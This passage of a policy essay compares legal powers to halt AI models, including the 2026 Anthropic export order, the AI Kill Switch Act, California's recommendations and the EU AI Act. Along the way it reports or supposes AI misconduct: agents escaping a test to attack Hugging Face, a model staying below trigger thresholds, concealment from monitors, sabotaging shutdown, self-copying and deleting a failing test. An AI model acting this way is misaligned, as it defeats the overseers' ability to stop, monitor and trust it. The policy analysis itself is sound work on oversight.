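The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* reports that both houses of Congress voted in 2019 to end an emergency at the southern border, but couldn't override President Trump's veto. In February 2026 the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency he had used to justify tariffs on Canada, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US House backs bid to end Canadian tariffs in rare rebuke* (2026). That was 68 votes short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025)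 counts 16 resolutions to end an emergency since the Act passed, one of which became law. It also finds that Congress doesn't routinely hold the Act's six-monthly reviews.

The yearly sunset has done little better, because the president can renew an emergency just by giving notice. Jimmy Carter declared the oldest surviving emergency in November 1979 over the Iran hostage crisis, and presidents have kept renewing it for more than 45 years.

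The number of national emergencies in force keeps growing. It was 34 in October 2019 (Federation of American Scientists, 2019), 38 in February 2021 (Federation of American Scientists, 2021) and 48 in August 2025 (The Preamble). Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists two more declarations by 24 June 2026, which would make 50. The true figure may be a little lower, because the list shows no renewal for a few declarations whose first anniversary had passed.

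The fifty emergencies aren't all abuses. Most of them support financial sanctions against foreign governments or individuals, and Congress has often been content to leave them alone. Still, there are far more permanent emergencies now than when Congress passed a law meant to end them.

Courts provide a partial check. Diamond explains that judges often treat whether an emergency exists as a political question that they shouldn't decide. They are more willing to ask whether a law permits the president's response. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's global tariffs in February 2026 because the law he relied on didn't permit them. Diamond wants judges to look harder at the facts when a government has repeatedly invoked doubtful emergencies.

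Several reforms would restore the majority's power by changing what happens when Congress does nothing. Under the June 2026 text of the ARTICLE ONE Act, an emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it, and later renewals would need approval too (Rep. Roy's office, 2026). A House committee unanimously approved an earlier version in 2024, but the full House never voted on it. *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) also calls on Congress to act. Somin's proposals, written with the legal scholar Joshua Braver, are short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer review by courts, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). A president could still act on the first day under any of these reforms.

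Exceptions can leave such a reform with little effect. A 2019 Senate bill would have required Congress to approve emergencies, except those under the law that presidents use for economic sanctions. This exception would have covered all but three of the 34 emergencies then in force.

### Emergency constitutions and disaster deaths

Governments often argue that broad emergency powers save lives. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt tested that claim by comparing countries.

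*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018) uses a database of national constitutions to build an index of emergency powers. The index reflects how easily a leader can declare an emergency, including who must approve it and what grounds are required, and what the leader may then do, such as suspend rights or dissolve parliament. About nine in ten constitutions have emergency provisions.

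Their later paper, *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), compared the index with the number of people killed in natural disasters, using regressions that allowed for each disaster's severity. Deaths were higher where the constitution gave the executive more advantages, and the effect was worse where an emergency was easier to declare. Bjørnskov and Voigt hadn't expected this. If strong emergency powers helped governments rescue people, countries with more of them should have had fewer deaths. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their own power.

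The finding doesn't prove that the constitutions caused the deaths. Countries whose constitutions give leaders sweeping powers may also have weaker hospitals or more corrupt officials, and statistical controls may not fully capture these differences. Governments also handle many disasters under ordinary laws without using the constitution's emergency provisions, and some may report deaths more honestly than others.

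Natural disasters also differ from dangerous training runs, which may go unnoticed. Everyone notices an earthquake, and most of the response consists of moving people and supplies. A narrow power to stop chips resembles neither that work nor the power to dissolve a parliament. The research is a reason to doubt the general claim that more power saves lives, but it can't establish how much delay would be safe.

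### Automatic triggers

With an automatic trigger, nobody has to make a decision during the emergency, because people choose the conditions beforehand and a machine acts when they occur. US stock exchanges introduced such triggers, called circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by 22.6 per cent in a day. Circuit breakers halt all trading when prices fall too far.

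Under the present rules, US stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent, though neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. At 20 per cent, the market closes until the next day. Nobody has to approve a halt, so no bank can persuade an official to delay it. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, these circuit breakers halted trading four times in ten days, including three times within minutes of the opening.

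The conditions can become outdated. The early rules halted trading when the Dow Jones index fell by a fixed number of points. By October 1997 share prices had risen so much that a fall of about 7 per cent closed the market for the day, which many people thought unnecessary. The exchanges then switched to percentages.

A trigger can also miss a crisis that takes an unexpected form. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9 per cent and recovered much of the loss within minutes, while some individual shares briefly traded for a penny. The market-wide circuit breaker required a 10 per cent fall, so it did not halt trading. A separate mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Regulators later added limits for individual shares and lowered the market-wide thresholds.

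People may also change their behaviour because they know about the trigger. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after 7 per cent. It closed the market twice in its first four trading days, the second time after less than half an hour, and regulators then suspended it. One common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before the halt could trap them. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) found a similar effect in a mathematical model of the market, where prices became more volatile as they approached the threshold.

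Similar triggers for compute could pause a run when it exceeded a limit on operations, when a test system opened an unapproved internet connection, or when staff left a serious alert unanswered. On the earlier figures of $100 million for a 100-day run, a 15-minute pause would cost only about $10,000. If software checked the run every minute and raised a false alarm once in 100,000 checks, it would pause the run needlessly once or twice in 100 days.

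An automatic trigger still can't act until a danger is detected. At OpenAI in July 2026, a trigger would have saved the five and a half hours that staff took to respond to the alert, but none of the 11 days before the alert. It also would not have stopped the agents from leaving each other messages unless someone had thought to list that as a danger.

A developer or a capable model that knew the threshold for an automatic trigger could stay just below it, and a rival might set off the trigger on purpose. The overseer could keep some thresholds secret, but then developers and courts could not easily check that it applied them equally. Automatic triggers work best for short pauses in response to dangers that engineers can measure, and when key-holders can still order a stop for any other reason.

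### Seven questions for an emergency power

Asking the same seven questions about any emergency power can reveal a missing safeguard. The table lists the answers for two American laws and for the pause that any two of seven key-holders could order.

| Question | FISA emergency surveillance | National Emergencies Act | Two-key pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | Surveillance that can't wait, with facts that would justify a court order | Whatever the president declares to be an emergency | Limited evidence that a run may be dangerous |
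| Who decides? | The Attorney General | The president | Any two key-holders |
| What does it permit? | Surveillance of a particular target | Powers from many other laws | Stopping one run |
| How soon does it act? | Once the Attorney General is satisfied | Immediately | Usually within an hour |
| When does it end? | Within seven days, unless a judge approves | After a year, unless the president renews it | After 72 hours, unless five holders extend it |
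| Who reviews it? | A court that usually hears one side | Congress, subject to a veto, and courts on some points | The key-holders themselves |
| What does misuse cost? | The government loses the use of what it collected | The Act sets no penalty | Nothing yet |

The pause is weakest on the last two questions. A tribunal that the key-holders don't appoint could review every pause within a month, without delaying the first response. The developer would be present, and the tribunal would have the automatic records. It could suspend a key-holder who had lied and order the overseer to compensate the developer for an unnecessary stop.

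The unnecessary pauses expected from 100 false alarms would cost about $127 million. If compensation came from the overseer's ordinary budget, as Ackerman suggests for wrongful detention, officials who had already spent most of that budget might hesitate to act in a real emergency. A separate reserve for honest mistakes would remove that pressure, while the overseer's own budget could still pay for pauses that the tribunal found dishonest or careless.

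## What can governments order now, and what would the proposals of 2026 change?

The two-key pause is still only a proposal, but the US government already stopped two AI models in June 2026 under export rules. It hasn't published the order. Legislators in Washington and officials in California have since proposed powers designed specifically for stopping AI models. Most of these powers would let governments stop a model that people are using, but it's much less clear that they would apply to one still in training.

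### The order of 12 June

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic offered a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was released to the public on 9 June with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted. Only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use it, through a programme run with the government.

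On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both versions, as Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026). Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both versions for everyone that evening. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. The government loosened the restrictions on Mythos 5 around 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

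Most of what is publicly known about the order's wording comes from Anthropic and The New York Times. Anthropic says the government cited national-security authorities and called the order an export-control directive. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, which may explain why the order covered employees. An executive order on AI signed a week earlier provided no other legal basis for the directive. Perez notes that the executive order doesn't name anyone who may halt a model and expressly declines to authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

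The government cited a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards to justify the suspension, but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

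Anthropic had an interest in restoring access to its model. Before access returned, it trained a new filter that blocked the bypass, so the weakness was evidently real and the company could repair it. The two sides have published too little to judge whether the weakness was dangerous enough to justify withdrawing the model from everyone.

The order stopped the models in an evening, which shows that a government can stop a widely used model within hours if the company cooperates. Restarting the models took 18 days. It isn't publicly known when officials learned of the bypass, so the order doesn't show how quickly the government can decide to stop a model.

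The order named only foreign nationals, but it also cut off Americans and the cyber-defenders who were using Mythos 5 to protect other people's systems. Anthropic knew too little about its users to cut off only some of them, so a disclosure limit can evidently make a stop broader as well as slower.

OpenAI also held back its GPT-5.6 model that month at the government's request. It complied under protest, and Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary agreements that date back to 2024. Such a request can work as fast as an order, but if the company agrees to it, a court has little to review.

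Neither case involved halting a training run. The June order cut off users of a finished model, and Anthropic's American staff could have kept training other models. An export order might remove foreign engineers from a run, but it would not stop the chips.

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that the episode showed the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Six weeks after the order, lawmakers introduced a bill whose sponsors agreed that export law was an awkward tool.

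### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill's main provisions would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it.

The Secretary would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these events would qualify:

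- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
- The model does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The model conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

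The Secretary could act on some warnings, because only the test of deaths or damage requires anyone to have suffered harm. This avoids the main difficulty with Ackerman's emergency constitution, which applies only after an actual attack. But the incident must already have happened, so evidence that a model is about to escape wouldn't be enough unless the model had also done something on the list.

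The bill's emergency clause requires an incident, but some supporters describe a wider power. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praises the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system poses a "credible risk" of catastrophe. That phrase appears in the part of the bill on what controls companies should build, not in the emergency clause.

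The trigger is also broad in places. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished is arguably pursuing a goal that nobody intended, and a Secretary looking for a pretext could probably find such an example at any large AI company. The main restraint is that the order must be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy. Deleting a test would hardly justify a shutdown, but a company might have to obey the order before it could argue that it was disproportionate.

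Consultation is a weak substitute for requiring a second party's approval. Neither adviser has a veto, so the Secretary could ignore them both. All the officials involved also answer to the president, who could pressure them together.

But consultation takes time. If the chance of reaching each of the four officials within an hour is 80 per cent, as assumed for the seven key-holders, the chance of reaching all four is 41 per cent, compared with 96.7 per cent for reaching at least four of the key-holders. If each official had an equally reachable deputy, the chance of reaching at least one person from each pair would be 85 per cent. The officials might catch a mistake, but letting the Secretary consult them after issuing a brief first order would keep much of that benefit without the wait.

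### Would the bill reach a training run?

For coverage to apply, the computing used to develop the model must have cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer "such technology" to third parties and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

The law's reach depends largely on whether "such technology" means one particular model or all of a company's large models. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If each model has to qualify separately, a new one would not be covered until at least the following January, and a company that replaced its models every few months might never have one that qualified. A model still in training wouldn't qualify either, because it has no customers or revenue. If the term means all of a company's large models, a large developer could be covered while its next model was still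 in training.

The incident must also occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, and the bill defines it as testing in a controlled environment. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the law would miss an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which began inside an OpenAI test with an unreleased model. A government lawyer could argue that the environment stopped being controlled when the agents reached the internet. OpenAI's lawyer could respond that it was still "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

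The table applies the bill to three incidents of 2026, treating each model as if it had cost more than $100 million to develop.

| Test | Bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, June | Attack on Hugging Face, July | Agent that evaded internet restrictions in training, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered to third parties? | Yes | Not the unreleased model | Only if the company's other models count |
| Earned $500 million the year before? | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself |
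| Outside structured testing? | Yes, unless testers found the bypass | Arguable | Probably |
| A listed incident? | Arguable, because users caused it | Yes, apart from the testing exclusion | Probably |

As introduced, Reps. Lieu and Moran's AI kill switch bill doesn't clearly cover the problems behind either the June order or the Hugging Face attack, though *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents it as a response to both.

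The Secretary could fix part of this without Congress. The bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered model every year, considering factors such as the model's abilities and the burden on small businesses. A new definition could include models that a company uses only internally. But the Secretary would have no similar power over the definition of an incident, so the testing exclusion would remain.

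Even a covered company might not have to stop training. The bill lists stopping inference (running a finished model to produce answers), cutting off users, suspending particular accounts and shutting the model down, but not stopping a training run. An order "may include" the listed actions, which leaves room for others, and a Secretary might argue that pausing training was proportionate after a dangerous incident. A company with expensive chips at stake would probably contest that in court.

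### Reports, appeals and penalties

The bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about the company's agents on 27 June. If the rule had covered that test and OpenAI had recognised an incident that day, its report would have been due by 12 July, the second day of the attack on Hugging Face. A 48-hour limit would have made it due by 29 June, twelve days before the attack began.

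Once the Secretary gives an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and the records of its activity, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The bill requires these steps "as soon as practicable" and sets no limit in hours. The department would then check compliance through an audit, remote data or an inspection. Such a check might have helped in July, when OpenAI reported its shutdown complete and found another version of the model six days later.

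A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

This sequence protects the public from delay but leaves the company dependent on a slow court. The bill gives the court no deadline, and the same court took 476 days to rule on the first order keeping the Campbell coal plant open.

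The introduced text also sets no end date for an order and doesn't require the Secretary to lift it when the danger has passed. The 48-hour limit on petitions makes this worse, because a repair usually takes longer than two days. Anthropic's repaired model returned 18 days after the June order. Under the bill, the company's chance to petition would have run out on 14 June, and the Secretary would have had no duty to consider the new filter. Sensible officials would presumably consider it anyway, but a captured Secretary could keep a rival's model off the market by leaving the order in place.

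Only companies can be penalized, by up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it would have good reason to obey. One with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and could treat the fine as an expense. But the department could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order would be harder to ignore.

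Another gap is that a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency might therefore pay nothing.

### For and against a federal switch

Supporters of the bill include Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who argues that no law guarantees that a developer can shut its system down, and that Congress should act before a crisis forces it to. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares a shutdown switch to the brakes that let cars go fast, since customers may trust a system more if its maker can stop it. Connor Leahy of ControlAI also supports the bill, but thinks the risk of superintelligent AI requires further measures.

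Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. A voter could want every AI company to have that capability but oppose this law because they don't trust the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when to order a shutdown.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the bill and treats the scenarios behind it as science fiction. It opens with one in which a rogue AI attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its controllers. An order to the developer would achieve little in that situation unless the developer had another way to access the servers.

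A mandatory switch could also do damage if an intruder used it, or if a hospital or power company depended on the model being shut down. The bill partly addresses such dependence by requiring the Secretary, when setting the technical requirements, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and measures short of a shutdown, including slowing the model, disabling one ability, or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. Protection against intruders would depend on how each company built its switch.

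Frazier and Lisa Klaassen warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it remains unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Perez thinks the phrase "kill switch" makes a problem of institutional design look like one of engineering. Lawmakers have to decide who may stop a system, what evidence they need to do so and whose knowledge counts.

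Giving many people authority doesn't guarantee that one of them will use it, even when the danger is visible. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The riders didn't act even though they needed no permission or technical knowledge, so people with a legal right to stop an AI model would probably also need training and drills.

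### California's recommendations

California wants the power to shut down AI models, two years after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required large developers to build a shutdown capability into theirs. He changed course after the incidents of the summer, and in September 2026 he told state agencies to recommend how a kill switch might work, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He announced their recommendations on 18 November.

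State officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report from the Anadolu news agency. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it temporarily. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and cancel the order once the imminent danger passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order.

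On paper, this has stronger safeguards than the federal bill, because it ends when the danger ends and requires a later inquiry. It also allows action before an incident. But "imminent" could be a hard standard to meet for a training run that might become dangerous in six weeks, and an official who waited for compelling evidence might act too late.

The developer would be the first responsible for containing the problem. The state would step in only if the company refused or was unable to act, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* and Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. This limits needless intervention, but officials would need to know when a company had been given enough time to act. On 27 June OpenAI was able to stop its test and was not refusing to, and a state official might have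 accepted its decision to continue.

Several other recommendations would help officials learn of problems sooner. Companies would report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days. For imminent catastrophic risks, the limit would be 24 hours, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Licensed outside auditors would test models and send the state unredacted findings.

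Those auditors could also be captured. Rif Saurous of METR, one of the organisations that studied the Hugging Face attack, told a state senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with companies they want to keep working with. The report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors instead of letting companies choose them. That would give auditors one less reason to overlook a warning, but it would also give officials more influence over the evidence they could later use to justify a shutdown.

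California would go further than the federal bill in regulating training. Testing would cover all stages of a model's training, development and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Al Bayan reports that companies would have to prepare containment procedures with their cloud providers, including stopping training runs. Independent experts would regularly test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers. Al Bayan acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

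The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their successors. Developers would have to disclose how much computing they devote to automating AI research, and officials could cap that work if it risked catastrophe. This would be compute oversight in the strict sense, applied before a model had any customers. It would depend heavily on accurate reporting, since a developer could describe experiments in automating AI research as ordinary testing.

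None of this is law. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation, and he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office. The old legislature's session ended on 30 November. The new one planned to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then adjourn until 4 January, when Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Chris Micheli, a legislative expert, thought a special session in December was unlikely and expected the new legislature to take it up in January, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). Becerra has said he will work with lawmakers on the recommendations.

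### Congress in December 2026

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If Congress doesn't, a member would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

Its prospects may improve after that. Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership, and Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Their Senate seats are still four short of the 60 votes that most bills need to pass there. CalMatters reports that President Trump has dismissed calls for an AI slowdown as a "conspiracy". He might therefore veto a shutdown bill, and Democrats alone couldn't override him.

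Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would include emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that neither this standard nor California's specifies what evidence would meet it. That is a fair criticism of the outline. A final text could give examples of such evidence, though a list meant to be complete would miss unforeseen dangers.

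Congress could also restrict what California does. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on oversight of advanced AI, would bar states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting requirements on developers. California's shutdown power might survive, but officials would have less information to guide its use. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, has outlined a new version that would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that her Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes by the end of November.

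### Europe and other countries

The European Union can already take general-purpose AI models off the market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, test a model, and request that its provider reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

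The procedure suits persistent problems better than sudden ones. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue in which the provider offers commitments, and it can require measures against a systemic risk only after testing has raised serious concern. The Act sets no emergency timetable for these steps.

The Act is also aimed mainly at models on the market. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a training run will pass the threshold of 10^25 operations, so the Commission may learn of a large run before it finishes. But the Act doesn't expressly list stopping the run among the measures the Commission can request, and it generally doesn't cover research and testing before release.

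A separate part of the Act, which doesn't apply yet, requires high-risk AI systems to have a "stop" button or something similar that brings them to a safe halt. Perez points out that it doesn't specify who may press the button, what counts as a safe state or who is responsible if nobody acts in time. A South Korean law provides for the emergency shutdown of "intelligent information services".

Perez surveyed 40 instruments of AI governance in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system. None gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when the system may run again.

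He also studied about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213. Two language models from different laboratories classified them separately under rules fixed in advance. In about 80 per cent, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority in cases of economic, informational and societal harm, and mostly the technical ability to stop in cases involving physical harm or AI agents.

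Those figures probably understate how often systems are stopped, because a system halted before it does harm never enters a record of harms. Few of the incidents can have resembled a dangerous training run. Still, the finding about agents suggests that a law like the AI Kill Switch Act is right to require a working switch as well as an order to use it. Perez would go further and require a switch at every place where an agent can be halted, with emergency authority over infrastructure as well as developers, so that an official could turn to the cloud company if the developer had lost control.

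### The measures compared

The table covers the same seven questions about these powers as the earlier discussion of emergency laws, plus two about training and legal status.

| Question | US export order, June 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | National-security concerns, with no published standard | A listed incident outside structured testing | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of lost control | A breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk |
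| Who decides? | The Commerce Department | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two officials | State officials, if the company can't or won't act | The European Commission |
| What does it permit? | Barring foreign nationals from a model | Slowing, suspending or shutting down a model | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat | Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model |
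| How soon does it act? | The company complied the same evening | No fixed time limit | Immediately | No emergency timetable |
| When does it end? | When the government lifts it; here, after 18 days | No end date | When the imminent danger has passed | No fixed date |
| Who reviews it? | No published review | The Secretary, then an appeals court | A court, then an inquiry by the emergency office | The EU's courts |
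| What does misuse cost the overseer? | No published penalty | Nothing specified | Nothing announced | Nothing specified |
| Does it reach a training run? | No | Doubtful | Apparently | Not clearly |
| Status in early December 2026 | Used and lifted | In committee | Not yet law | In force |

None of these measures requires several independent people to agree before the first order is issued. On the earlier assumptions, a single decision-maker has a 10 per cent chance of being captured, while the chance that at least four out of seven are captured is 0.27 per cent. The drafters have mostly left protection against abuse to the courts.

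### Changes to the federal bill

Congress could extend the AI Kill Switch Act to training with few changes. It could apply the size tests to the company instead of the model, and require companies to maintain the ability to pause a training run. The Act would then cover an unreleased model at a large developer from its first day.

The testing exclusion could be narrowed to apply only while a test's effects stay inside the test environment. Some exclusion is useful because companies might test less, and so find fewer dangers, if every alarming test result could lead to a government shutdown. Under the narrower version, OpenAI could have let its agents attack imitation targets as often as it liked, but their return to the open internet on 8 July would have counted as an incident.

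A wider law would also give a captured Secretary more power to abuse, so orders under it should have an end date. The first order could lapse after 72 hours unless a judge approved an extension, with the company present to answer the government's case. The company should be able to seek release from the order whenever it had new evidence, such as proof of a repair. The Secretary could still stop the model alone on the first day, then consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence while it was stopped.
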